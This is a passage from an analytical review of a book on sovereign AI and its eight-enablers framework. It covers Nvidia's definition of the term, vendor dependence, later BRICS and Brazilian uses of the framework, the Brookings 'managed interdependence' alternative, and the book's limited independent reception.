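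Nvidia's definition of sovereign AI is closer to Belli's than the editors acknowledge. In a February 2024 blog post, the company described it as a nation's ability to "produce artificial intelligence using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". This overlaps with the enablers on computing, data and skills, and the "business networks" resemble the market for AI products that Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze wanted to add. The definition leaves out regulation, however, and the editors have good reason to be suspicious of it because Nvidia would supply much of the infrastructure.

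They have less reason to imply that the companies took the idea from Belli. Their evidence is that the blog posts appeared after the Kyoto meeting. Nvidia says its work with governments began in 2019, although it may have started calling that work "sovereign" only later. Both companies would have had a commercial interest in the idea whether or not anyone there had read a paper from an IGF coalition.

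The criticism of vendors holds regardless of who used the term first. A country that buys all its AI infrastructure from one foreign supplier has little control if the supplier raises prices or the supplier's home government restricts exports. Yet hardly any country can build everything itself, and even Belli's strategy of using several suppliers involves buying from such vendors. Governments would benefit more from knowing which contract terms preserve their freedom to switch, which the overview does not cover.

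### Later uses of the framework

Belli and his colleagues have done most of the later work. In his February 2026 email, he said they had spent two years applying the framework to AI sovereignty in the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and South Africa, and linked to a thematic journal section that came out of this work. He had also discussed the research at an Indian webinar held to prepare for the country's AI summit.

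According to an essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) in September, the CyberBRICS project had applied the enablers "for the past four years" to study technological dependence, though the framework was first presented in May 2023, less than three and a half years earlier. The essay repeats the book's criticism that governments invoke sovereignty to justify spending and regulation but often have no concrete plan for achieving it. Belli's framework is open to a similar criticism because it sets no priorities or thresholds.

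Two Brazilian ministers, Luciana Santos and Esther Dweck, wrote the introduction and preface to *Soberania Digital e Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2026), a book by Belli, Gaspar and colleagues on Brazil's path to technological autonomy. Their contributions show that the subject interests people with power over policy, but not that any ministry has used the eight enablers to decide what to fund.

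The DAIG Coalition's *DAIG Activity Report 2025* (2025) calls the updated book the coalition's "flagship study", but announces a different subject for its 2026 report, AI safety and security. The coalition prepared for the 2026 report with a day of discussions in Rio in July 2025, attended by Brazilian officials and companies including Meta and Nubank.

### Sovereignty or managed interdependence?

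In February 2026 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argued for "managed interdependence" in AI. This is closer to Belli's idea of sovereignty than the two terms suggest. He rejects autarky, and the final edition describes a sovereign country as one that cooperates with "as many partners as possible" on fair terms while avoiding technological dependence, all of which a supporter of managed interdependence could accept.

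The two ideas could still lead to different budgets. Belli and Gaspar rank none of the eight enablers above the others, so their framework encourages a government to build some capacity in each. A government that starts from interdependence could instead rent its computing power abroad indefinitely, provided it had several suppliers and enforceable contracts, and spend the savings on schools or the power grid. The second approach may be more realistic for a small country, but it carries more risk if foreign governments impose sanctions or export controls, which Belli most wants countries to be able to withstand.

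### Independent reception

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find, and most of the published response comes from people connected to it. The announcements are by Belli and the coalition. A notice from the Digital Constitutionalism Network (DCN) celebrates the chapter by its member Nicola Palladino but does not assess the volume. Researchers on digital sovereignty do cite Belli's 2023 framework as a list of what autonomy requires. Citing the list doesn't mean they have tested it, but it does show that the enablers have reached some readers outside his circle.

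By December 2026, the Springer edition had been out for less than a year, and academic reviews often take longer to appear. But the preliminary version had been free to download since October 2023. The most detailed criticism of the framework is still the one Joshi wrote for the book.
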